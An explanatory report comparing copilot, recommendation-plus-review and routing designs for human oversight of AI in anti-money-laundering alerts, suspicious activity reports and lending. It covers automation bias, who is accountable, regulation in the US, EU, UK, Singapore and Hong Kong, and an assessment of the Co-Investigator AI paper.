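# Human review of AI in regulated financial decisions: choosing between copilot, recommendation and routing designs

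## The three designs and the decisions they are used for

The law holds banks, brokers and insurers, and sometimes named employees, responsible for deciding whom to accept as a customer, which unusual payments to investigate, whom to report to the authorities and whom to lend to. Software has done part of this work for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules to transactions. AI systems can now do much more. Depending on how a firm sets them up, they collect the evidence, write the summary, propose the answer, or close the case without human review. The firm remains responsible in every case, so it has to decide when a person gets involved and what that person does. Saying that "a human reviews it" is too vague, because the phrase covers at least three different arrangements.

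### Copilot, recommendation plus review, and routing

Two questions separate the arrangements: who forms the first judgement on a case, and which cases does a person see?

In a copilot design, AI gathers or summarises information or drafts text, and a person makes and records the decision on every case. In recommendation plus review, AI recommends an outcome for every case, and a person reviews it before it takes effect, either accepting it or overriding it with a different decision. In routing, AI sends some cases to a person and lets the rest go through without individual human review.

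| Design | Who forms the first judgement? | Which cases does a person see? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The person | All of them |
| Recommendation plus review | The AI | All of them |
| Routing | The AI, at least on whether the case needs a person | Only those the AI sends |

In copilot and recommendation designs, every case has a case decision-maker, the person who decides or signs off that case. In routing designs, many cases have no case decision-maker, and the nearest accountable person is the process owner, who is responsible for the rules, thresholds and controls used to decide cases in bulk.

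None of this depends on how advanced the software is. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, similarly says in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

### Four tasks

Onboarding is the decision to accept a customer. It rests on customer due diligence, the checks by which a firm identifies a customer and assesses the risk of dealing with them. The firm also records what it expects the customer to use the account for, so that later monitoring can compare actual use with expected use. NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement between New York's financial regulator and the payments company Block, gives an example of weak checks. Some 25 to 30 people connected to a Russian criminal network opened 8,359 accounts on Block's Cash App, using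 falsified information and automatically generated email addresses and phone numbers, before the company noticed.

Escalation starts with an alert, which a monitoring or screening system raises when a customer or transaction may need investigation. An analyst in first-line review checks it quickly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on using language models in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, lists three possible results: the activity has a benign explanation, it needs continued monitoring, or it should become a case for deeper investigation. To escalate the alert, the analyst passes it to second-line review, where investigators or compliance staff have more time and the authority to take it further. In a small bank, the same employee may do several of these jobs.

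A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report to the authorities of suspected financial crime; many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners share, describes the usual sequence. An investigator researches the activity, writes up the findings and may recommend filing or not filing. One person or a committee then makes the final decision. The bank does not have to prove a crime, and the manual calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment". The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. This period starts when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something, which can be well after the alert. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* cites a 2024 survey of banks that put the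 work at 21.41 hours per report on average. A decision not to file can leave much less of a record, because the Bank Secrecy Act does not require a firm to document it, as guidance from the NCUA (2025), the US credit union regulator, confirms.

Loan decisions differ from the others. The lender estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, then approves, refuses or adjusts the terms. The applicant learns the answer and can dispute it, whereas a bank must never tell a customer that it has filed a SAR. Lenders also get one-sided feedback, because they find out which approved loans go bad but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

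### One case under each design

In an invented example, a small firm imports kitchenware and sells it wholesale to shops. When it opened its account eighteen months ago, it told the bank to expect bank transfers and very little cash. In the past three weeks it has made eleven cash deposits, each between $8,000 and $9,800, for a total of $98,400, and it has wired most of the money abroad within a day or two.

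US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A run of deposits just under that amount suggests structuring, which means splitting up cash to avoid the report. Structured transactions can require a SAR once they add up to $5,000, according to a summary of the rules by the law firm Davis Polk. Banks run filters for this pattern, and one of FFIEC's examples looks for cash between $7,000 and $10,000. The import firm's deposits set off one of these filters.

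There could be an innocent explanation. The firm may have started selling at weekend markets, and its insurer may refuse to cover more than $10,000 of cash on the premises. But a teller wrote in a branch note, which the AI does not read, that three different people had brought in the cash and that one of them could not say what the firm sells. Suppose the right answer is to escalate.

With a copilot, the analyst opens the alert and sees on one page the deposits and wires in date order, the firm's statements at onboarding, and any earlier alerts, which analysts used to collect from several systems. The page includes no assessment of the activity, so the analyst has to work out whether market stalls could plausibly bring in $98,400 in three weeks, decide what else to look up, perhaps ring the branch, and write a conclusion with reasons. By signing, the analyst attests to having examined the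 evidence and reached that conclusion.

With recommendation plus review, the same page opens with a proposal to close the alert because the cash is consistent with new retail sales, with 88% confidence. At this bank, accepting the proposal takes one click and overriding it takes a written paragraph. By signing, the analyst attests that they either checked the proposal and agreed with it or replaced it. A diligent analyst may do the same work as with the copilot, call the branch and override the proposal. But the design does not require that work, and a careful acceptance leaves much the same record as a careless one.

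With routing, the AI gives each alert a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system closes everything below 20. The import firm scores 14, so the system closes its alert without an analyst opening it or anyone signing it off. The only related signature is that of the process owner, who approved the cut-off last spring without knowing the import firm existed. If the firm had scored 35, the alert would have gone to an analyst, and the bank would still have had to choose whether to give that analyst a blank page or a proposed answer. Financial firms can combine the designs in this way, so one process may need to be described stage by stage.

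### Two kinds of error, and why most alerts are false

Closing the import firm's alert would be a false clear, which means closing or approving a case that should have been escalated, refused or reported. The opposite error is a needless escalation, which means escalating a case that should have been closed. The equivalent in onboarding and lending is delaying or turning away an honest applicant. For a given model, moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other.

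False clears are harder to discover than needless escalations. A second reviewer may spend an afternoon on a needless escalation and find nothing, but nobody reviews a false clear, so the firm may learn of it only years later, if at all.

Most of the daily work is needless because most alerts are false. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 US banks, counted about 16 million alerts and just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017, or roughly 4 reports for every 100 alerts. This ratio is at best a rough guide to how many alerts are false, because several alerts can feed one report, and an alert that ends without a report may still have concerned a real criminal. Other estimates are similar but vary widely. A paper from Swift, the interbank messaging network, puts false alerts at about 70 to 95% and the share that become reports at 2 to 10%, but warns that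 such data are hard to collect.

Part of the reason is that monitoring systems flag unusual behaviour, and honest people also do unusual things. FFIEC mentions inheritances, gifts and property sales, any of which can put an unusually large sum through an account.

*Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) tested detection models on synthetic accounts, 20% of which were suspicious. At one setting, a model caught 60% of the suspicious accounts and wrongly flagged 15% of the innocent ones, so half of its flags were right. If only 1 account in 100 were suspicious and those two rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 accounts the model would catch 60 of the 100 suspicious ones and flag 1,485 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Fewer than 4 flags in 100 would be right, solely because suspicious accounts were rarer.

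Better targeting can reduce the share of alerts that waste analysts' time. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts carry other people's criminal money. After the system replaced a set of rules, the share of alerts that were worth an analyst's time rose from 61% to 89%. The rules already performed far better than general transaction monitoring, presumably because they looked for one type of offender, so the result may not carry over to a bank's whole alert queue.

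When most alerts are false, accuracy is also a poor measure of an AI that advises on them. If 4 alerts in 100 deserve escalation, an AI that recommends closing all 100 is right 96% of the time but misses the 4 that matter.

### Automation bias

A reviewer who works with such a system for a few months will find that agreeing with it almost always turns out fine. This makes automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, more likely. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes two kinds of resulting error: errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it against other information, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning.

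Both errors can occur in the import firm's case. An analyst who accepts "close" without comparing the deposits with the firm's onboarding statements makes an error of commission. An analyst who reads a fair and accurate summary but never asks whether the branch had anything to add makes an error of omission. A copilot that makes no recommendation removes the risk of wrong advice, but its summary can still leave out the teller's note. With routing, omission can happen on a larger scale if staff come to treat a case's absence from their queue as evidence that somebody has checked it.

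Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti draw on found that people over-rely more when they are overloaded and when the output is hard to verify. Higher accuracy can also increase over-reliance, since people stop checking a system that seldom fails. People working through an alert queue are likely to be overloaded and to find the output hard to verify. When most alerts are false, a system can also be right most of the time just by recommending dismissal. Experiments give some idea of how strong over-reliance is and what reduces it, and they matter most for designs in which the person reviews a proposed answer.

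### In the loop and on the loop

Regulators and vendors more often classify these arrangements as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the US examiner framework (which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI), defines both terms. Human in the loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before it goes ahead. Human on the loop means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene.

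Copilot and recommendation plus review both put a human in the loop, so the term doesn't distinguish them, even though the person does quite different work in each. Cases that a router closes by itself have at most a human on the loop, and whether they have even that depends on what counts as "practical". A manager who watches the closures daily, samples some of them and can switch the router off is on the loop. A manager who gets a monthly chart of closure volumes probably isn't, at least in the import firm's case, because the money has left the country by the time the chart arrives.

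The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee demands that the reviewer be informed and independent. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds a condition from engineering, which is that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgement in the time available.

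### Where the designs blur

A firm can buy one design and end up using another. The most common example is probably a copilot whose summary ends with "no concerns found". That is a proposed outcome, so the analyst is reviewing a recommendation, whatever the product is called. Milder wording can have the same effect. In the money-mule project, analysts said that the AI's written narratives "provide clear guidance into why an alert is classified as higher risk". They found this helpful, and it pointed them to warning signs they did not usually monitor, but it also means that the AI had formed the first judgement. A designer can check for this by asking whether an analyst could fill in the outcome box from the summary alone.

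The other slip is the priority queue, in which AI ranks alerts by risk and analysts work down from the top. A person is supposed to review every case, but if the analysts never reach the bottom, the ranking determines which cases people see. The queue then becomes a routing design, with a cut-off that depends on how many analysts are working that day. High alert volumes can make this unavoidable. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a rule-based system produces about 533,000 alerts a day, more than any plausible team could open, so analysts would have to pick an arbitrary sample.

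For example, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, found in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) that U.S. Bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring system produced. An employee noted that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". Even alerts that got past the caps could go unreviewed. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that the system had flagged over 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100. When staff sampled activity just below the alert limits, an average of half the activity they reviewed over one year led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

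A queue that people finish late is a less clear case. Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, and NYDFS found that from February 2021 to September 2022 the company took an average of 129 days to file a SAR after an alert. Somebody did eventually review those cases, but for about four months on average the customers could keep moving money much as if the company had cleared them. US examiners check for the underlying cause. FFIEC's procedures state that a bank should not tailor its volume of alerts and investigations solely to its existing staff.

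## Establish who is accountable for the decision

When a bank says that a human is accountable for an AI-assisted decision, it may mean the analyst who closed the alert, the manager who set up the queue or the executive in charge of preventing financial crime. Each controls different things. Saying that a human is accountable means very little if each assumes that another is responsible for the mistakes.

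### Four roles

The case decision-maker is accountable for looking at the evidence in each case and reaching a conclusion that follows from it. They control little else. For example, an analyst usually has no say in which software the bank bought, how many alerts arrive in a day or how long they can spend on each one.

The process owner decides which data the AI reads, how it words its output, where the cut-off sits and how many closed cases somebody checks. Firms often split this job. A vendor supplies a default cut-off, a data team adjusts it and a committee approves the result, and a year later nobody can explain why it is 20 rather than 15. One named person should sign off on the choice, even if many people contribute to it.

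The senior executive, such as the head of financial crime or chief risk officer, runs the whole area. They are accountable for appointing a competent process owner, giving that person enough staff, and acting when the reports show a problem. Nobody expects the executive to know about the kitchenware importer.

The firm holds the licence, owes the legal duties and pays most of the fines. It can't pass those duties to an employee or a software vendor. Of the roles, the firm's is the least useful for choosing a design, because the firm is responsible under all of them.

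### How the weight moves

In a copilot design, the case decision-maker bears most of the accountability. Suppose the analyst closes the import firm's alert without asking who brought in the cash. That is the analyst's error, since the judgement was theirs and they could have called the branch. The process owner is also partly accountable. Somebody decided that the AI would not read branch notes, and if nobody told the analysts, they had reason to think the page was complete.

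With recommendation plus review, the analyst still signs the file, but the process owner has much more influence over whether that signature reflects a proper review. Suppose the bank expects each analyst to clear 120 alerts in a seven-hour day. That allows three and a half minutes per alert, and a call to the branch takes ten. An analyst who investigates properly will fall behind by mid-morning, while one who accepts the AI's proposals will meet the target. The bank can discipline an analyst who wrongly clears an alert, but its target made the error likely. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. A fair way to divide responsibility is to ask whether the reviewer could have reached the right answer with the time, information and authority they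 had. If not, the process owner is accountable for the error.

With routing, the process owner is accountable for the import firm's false clear. Suppose 30,000 of the bank's 50,000 alerts a year score below 20, and 1 in 200 of those should have gone to an investigator. The cut-off then produces 150 false clears a year. The process owner can't know which customers will be wrongly cleared, but accepted roughly that many false clears by approving the cut-off, even if nobody calculated the number. Analysts remain responsible only for the cases that reach them.

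Routing therefore replaces the judgements that dozens of analysts used to make over a year with one judgement about a threshold. An auditor can examine one documented choice far more easily than 30,000 hurried ones, but a mistake in that choice affects every case it covers. Authorities do pursue the people responsible for such limits, as FinCEN did with the former U.S. Bank executive.

### The United States: soft guidance and some hard duties

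US regulators have written a good deal about AI and human oversight in 2026, but most of it is not binding. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standard and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster point out that it still gives banks an idea of what an examiner may consider.

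The framework ties the level of human oversight to the potential consequences of the use, its autonomy, how easily an error can be undone and how many cases it handles. The OCC adds that uses with higher consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy and more direct human oversight. It also gives examiners an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Under the framework, a bank may classify a use by its consequences, how much agency the machine has and the degree of human oversight. Morrison Foerster lists reversibility, customer impact and the scope of the system's permissions among the possible factors.

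For the import firm, this suggests that the same scoring model could need two classifications, depending on how it is used. A bad score delays review by a few hours if the model only sorts a queue that analysts finish every day, but if the model closes alerts, a bad score lets the money leave the country, where it is hard to recover. The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An average would hide rare events such as the 150 false clears by the hypothetical router above, which is right on 99.5% of the alerts it closes.

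Under the framework's governance component, boards and senior management identify "accountable executives and use-case owners", who correspond fairly closely to the senior executive and the process owner. A bank that can name only its analysts has not identified the people accountable for the decision.

The OCC issued its other document, *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13), jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026. It covers how banks build, validate and monitor quantitative models, and replaces guidance from 2011. It also rescinds a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money-laundering compliance. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

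In a few seconds, one alert can pass through some tools that the guidance covers and others that it does not. The guidance excludes generative AI, which writes text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. In the import firm's case, it probably does not cover the filter that flagged the cash deposits. It does cover the risk score of 14, assuming a conventional statistical model produced the score, but not a summary written by a language model.

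Banks are still expected to control the systems that the guidance excludes. Cutover's *What SR 26-2 means for banks deploying agentic AI*, a vendor's commentary that uses the Federal Reserve's name for the same guidance, quotes a passage saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the document omits. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that examiners will still ask how a bank tests such systems and who challenges them. That seems right, and the November framework lists questions they could ask. When the agencies issued the guidance, they also planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, so the gap may not last.

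Brokers answer to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. Its 2026 annual oversight report (FINRA, 2025) creates no new requirements but explains how existing ones apply. Under FINRA's Rule 3110, a firm must have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If the firm uses generative AI in that system, its procedures may need to cover the model's reliability and accuracy. Member firms most commonly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, which looks like copilot work.

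FINRA is more concerned about agents, which may act "without human validation and approval", exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or reason through so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. It invites firms to consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. It also mentions logging prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use when. Without the version record, a process owner asked about a closure from March may test a model that the firm only installed in June.

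Rule 3110 also shows that routing is older than AI. The rule requires a registered principal (a qualified supervisor) to review the firm's securities transactions, but its supplementary material lets firms use a reasonably designed risk-based system instead of examining each transaction in detail. Firms that do this have to defend the system's design.

Lenders have a firmer duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed the lender's internal standards isn't enough. Nor can the lender use the complexity of its model as an excuse for not explaining the decision.

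Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system refused the applicant, the reasons given must relate to the factors it scored. If a person judged the application, the reasons must relate to the factors in the file that the person actually reviewed. In a recommendation design, the AI might propose refusal because of a short credit history, while the loan officer agrees to refuse because the applicant's income is unstable. If the software then prints the AI's reason on the letter, the applicant gets the wrong explanation. The form should therefore ask reviewers for their reasons when they accept a proposal as well as when they override one.

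### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Firms can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If they rely on the contract or consent exception, they must offer at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result.

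European data protection authorities addressed how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 in guidelines first adopted in 2017. Under these guidelines, a firm can't avoid the article by adding a token human. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's output and has no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

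In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". In the case before it, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, supplied her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the company gave only a general outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the lender would be unable to explain the score, and the bureau, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so.

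The judgment concerned a score that passed between two companies, so it does not settle when a reviewer inside one bank is drawing too strongly on that bank's own model. But its reasoning poses a problem for any recommendation design in which people accept nearly every recommendation. A bank whose reviewers override 1 refusal in 500 will find it hard to show that they decide anything. A low override rate alone doesn't prove that they decide nothing, because reviewers of a very accurate model should seldom disagree with it. The bank needs evidence that its reviewers catch the model's errors.

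The UK has loosened its restrictions on solely automated decisions and defined such decisions in statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Firms may make significant decisions this way on most ordinary legal grounds, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

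The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, said in its guidance on AI that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other factors and have the authority to go against it. The ICO wrote this for the old Article 22 and began revising its guidance after the 2025 Act, so designers should work from the current version.

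A copilot is the safest of the three designs, as long as the person really forms the judgement. Recommendation plus review falls outside the restrictions only if the review is genuine. A router that refuses applicants by itself clearly falls within them. Some lenders could avoid the worst of the problem by automating approvals and sending every likely refusal to a person. Automated approvals also have legal effects, but few applicants contest them.

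When a router closes an alert, the customer carries on as before, so it is hard to see a significant effect on them, whereas automatically freezing their account would clearly have one. The GDPR also protects people, not companies, so the import firm is not covered if it is incorporated. These rules guard against wrongful refusals but do almost nothing to prevent false clears. Anti-money-laundering law puts pressure on firms to avoid those. From July 2027, EU anti-money-laundering law will also require meaningful human intervention in decisions to accept or refuse customers.

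### The EU's AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, which is unusual in legislation, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, particularly where the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision. Article 26 requires a firm that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

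This divides responsibility more sensibly than many internal policies do. The provider is responsible for making oversight possible, and the firm is responsible for choosing and equipping the overseer. An analyst with three and a half minutes per case and a one-click accept button could reasonably say that neither had done its part. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, however, because people who know about it can still exhibit it at the end of a long shift. A training slide on the subject is therefore poor evidence of effective oversight.

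The article covers only some financial decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and the list does not include banks' anti-money-laundering monitoring. The exemption for systems that only do preparatory work is unavailable to a credit copilot that profiles people, as most tools for assessing borrowers do.

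The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, so a firm should check the consolidated text before planning around either date.

### Named executives in the United Kingdom

UK financial regulation also holds individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and brokers must assign defined responsibilities to named senior managers, whom the regulators approve. Each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it must show that they failed to take the steps a person in their position could reasonably have been expected to take.

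The regime has no exception for AI, and buying the technology doesn't remove the duty. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks and insurers, fined TSB Bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. When TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, many lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its outsourcing properly, including by testing a key supplier's assurances that it was ready. An executive who accepts an AI vendor's accuracy figures without asking how the system performs on the bank's own customers would be in a similar position.

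What counts as reasonable steps for AI is still unclear. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct, explain what it expects of senior managers when AI harms consumers. The committee also accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected that description in the Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

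The regime fits a router rather well. A senior manager can show that they took reasonable steps by producing the paper that set the threshold, the estimate of false clears, the sampling results and a record of what they did when those results got worse. With recommendation plus review, the manager may be tempted to rely on the lazier defence that a trained person approved every case. That defence ought to fail if the manager had figures showing that reviewers were approving cases automatically.

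### Singapore and Hong Kong

In 2018, Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), published principles on AI in finance that call for an appropriate internal authority to approve the use of AI in decision-making. The principles also hold firms accountable for models they buy as well as those they build, and call for customers to have a channel for requesting a review. Guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025 include human oversight among the controls for an AI system's life cycle.

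Hong Kong's regulators are more specific about the reviewer. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop in the early stage of deploying customer-facing generative AI. In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission required brokers and advisers that use a language model to produce investment advice or research to have a person check its output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The banking requirement depends partly on the stage of deployment, so a bank might relax human review once it has evidence about the system, while the securities requirement depends on the risk of the use.

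### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

A disagreement about human review became public in May 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a human in the loop.

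Breeden (2026) made a version of the argument herself a month later. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, she said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". She was describing systems that chain actions together at scale and speed, such as agents that trade in markets or that shop and pay on a consumer's behalf. If a person had to approve each step, most of the benefit of using these systems would be lost, or the person would approve without looking.

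The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025 said agentic AI challenged the whole concept of human review. Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. These firms have an interest in needing fewer reviewers, but their view is consistent with research on automation bias, since a reviewer who approves almost everything adds cost and a false sense of safety.

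One reason to keep a person in individual decisions is that executives are mostly held accountable after the harm, and only if somebody discovers it. That works tolerably for a trading system whose losses appear the same day, but much less well for false clears, which may never come to light. Holding an executive accountable for the whole system also gives a refused applicant nobody to talk to, although EU and UK law entitle that applicant to human intervention. Finally, some evidence exists only in the individual case. A committee that sets thresholds would not have learned that the man with the cash couldn't say what his company sold.

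The two sides are closer than the headline implies. Breeden did not offer existing accountability rules as a complete substitute, and said that they might also need more sophisticated frameworks. The FSB's report on AI adoption keeps both ideas. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among the 12 sound practices in the June consultation draft, and Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* lists another, that firms define clear roles and responsibilities. Lai's *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (2026) reports that the final version, published in October, also has 12 practices. In a speech quoted by Burges Salmon (2026), the FCA's chief executive likewise combined the two ideas, saying that accountability "must remain clear" and calling for the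 right human oversight.

Breeden's objection applies most strongly to approving every action of a fast agent, but most of the decisions covered here are slower. The filing deadline for a suspicious activity report, for example, leaves time for someone to read it. First-line alerts are an intermediate case because there are so many of them. Moving them to a router can be defensible, but only if the process owner takes on the responsibility the analysts gave up. A firm that removes the reviewer but leaves "overall accountability" with an executive who has never seen the error rate satisfies neither side of the argument.

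In 2024, Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, said he expected banks to use AI first as an input to human decisions, then as a copilot and finally as an agent, and he wanted clear controls between the stages (*Hsu*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). One such control could be a rule that no process moves to the next stage until someone has accepted responsibility in writing for the errors that the previous reviewer was accountable for.

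The table below shows who is accountable for the decision in each design. In all of them, the firm remains responsible to its regulator, and the senior executive remains responsible for whether the arrangement as a whole was reasonable.

| Design | Who decides the case? | Who answers for errors? | What record proves it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | The case decision-maker | Mainly the case decision-maker; the process owner for gaps or mistakes in what the AI supplied | The person's own reasons, the evidence they opened, and a saved copy of the AI's summary |
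| Recommendation plus review | The case decision-maker, if the review is real; otherwise in effect the AI | The case decision-maker for careless review; the process owner for time limits, missing information or a screen that made careful review unlikely | The AI's proposal and model version, the reviewer's reasons for accepting or overriding, the time spent, and test results showing that reviewers catch errors |
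| Routing | For cases the AI closes, nobody individually: the rule decides. For cases it sends on, the case decision-maker | The process owner for every case closed without review; the case decision-maker only for cases received | The signed and dated approval of the threshold, the estimate of false clears accepted with it, each closed case's score and model version, and the results of sampling closed cases |

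## Design a copilot that leaves the judgement with the person

A copilot leaves most of the accountability with the analyst, which is fair only if the analyst can still judge the case. Omitting a recommendation does not guarantee that they can. Before the analyst starts reading, the software has chosen which records to fetch, which facts to show and how to word them, and any of these choices can change the outcome.

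### From records to decision

The copilot first retrieves records linked to the customer from the bank's systems. Analysts who did this by hand knew which systems they had opened and which had returned an error, but with a copilot they see only the records it finds. If the section for earlier alerts is empty, there may have been none, or the search may have missed them because an older system spells the firm's name differently. The teller's note about the import firm is lost at this step.

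The copilot then selects evidence. The import firm might have 2,000 transactions over eighteen months, and a page has room for about thirty. The copilot shows the cash deposits and the wires because those set off the filter. The analyst no longer sees the firm's ordinary weeks, so they have less sense of how odd the last three were. They also can't tell from the selection whether transactions they would expect are missing from the account. A firm that had started selling at markets, for example, would probably pay for its pitches and take some card payments.

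Summarising replaces the original wording. Suppose the onboarding form contains the remark "may consider retail in future", and the summary turns this into "planned expansion into retail". The analyst can't tell from the summary how tentative the remark was, who made it or whether anyone checked it.

When a copilot drafts a continuous account of the facts, the fluent text usually hides gaps in what is known. An analyst's own notes tend to show those gaps. The draft also gives only one explanation, so the analyst doesn't see the others that the same facts would support.

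The analyst then decides and signs. Having read the draft, they can't know what they would have concluded from the records alone, so neither they nor the bank can tell how much the draft changed their opinion.

### Co-Investigator AI

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that completes every step of a SAR except the last. They first gave case data directly to general language models, which handled simple cases. When a case had several subjects and a long transaction history, the models invented interactions and transactions, even after instructions not to add anything, and checking the drafts took up all the time saved. The team therefore divided the work among agents, programs that each handle one part of the job.

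The first layer sorts the alert's transactions, account data and risk signals into structured summaries. A privacy filter masks sensitive details before any text goes to an outside language model, and restores them in the draft. One agent looks for broad warning signs and ranks the likely types of crime, such as romance scams or the exploitation of elderly customers, with a confidence score for each. A planning agent uses this ranking to choose which specialist agents to run. These look for patterns such as a sudden rise in payment volume, links to high-risk countries or suspicious wording in messages. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists, and a narrative agent writes the draft.

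A validation agent then checks the draft. It compares amounts, dates and identities with the sorted data, and the risks described with the specialist agents' findings. It also consults stored regulatory guidance and earlier narratives. If something doesn't match, the system alerts the investigator. This should catch many invented transactions, but it can't catch a record that never reached the first layer, because the validation agent works from the same data as the agent that wrote the draft. It could also miss a wrong crime type. If the planning agent never ran the specialist that would have found the real problem, the draft would still agree with the findings.

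The investigator reviews and edits the draft, and the system uses the edits to improve later drafts. Naik and colleagues say they deliberately avoided an "approve-and-go" process, but they describe no step that requires the investigator to open the underlying records or form a view before reading the draft. If the investigator has already decided to file, a draft SAR only helps with the writing, but if they are still deciding, it is in effect a recommendation to file.

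The team compared the system's drafts with narratives written by investigators, using fixed rules to check facts such as dates and a second language model to judge similarity of meaning. Six investigators from a fintech company also rated drafts from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper divides these scores by five and reports that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of investigators' time, but nobody timed the work. The same calculation would turn the lowest possible rating into a 20% time saving. Because 3.06 is very close to the middle of the scale, it is better read as a lukewarm opinion of the system's efficiency.

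The evaluation had no comparison group writing SARs without the system. Nobody planted errors in the drafts to see whether investigators would find them, or counted the relevant facts the drafts left out. The evaluation therefore can't show whether the reports investigators would sign are better or worse than before.

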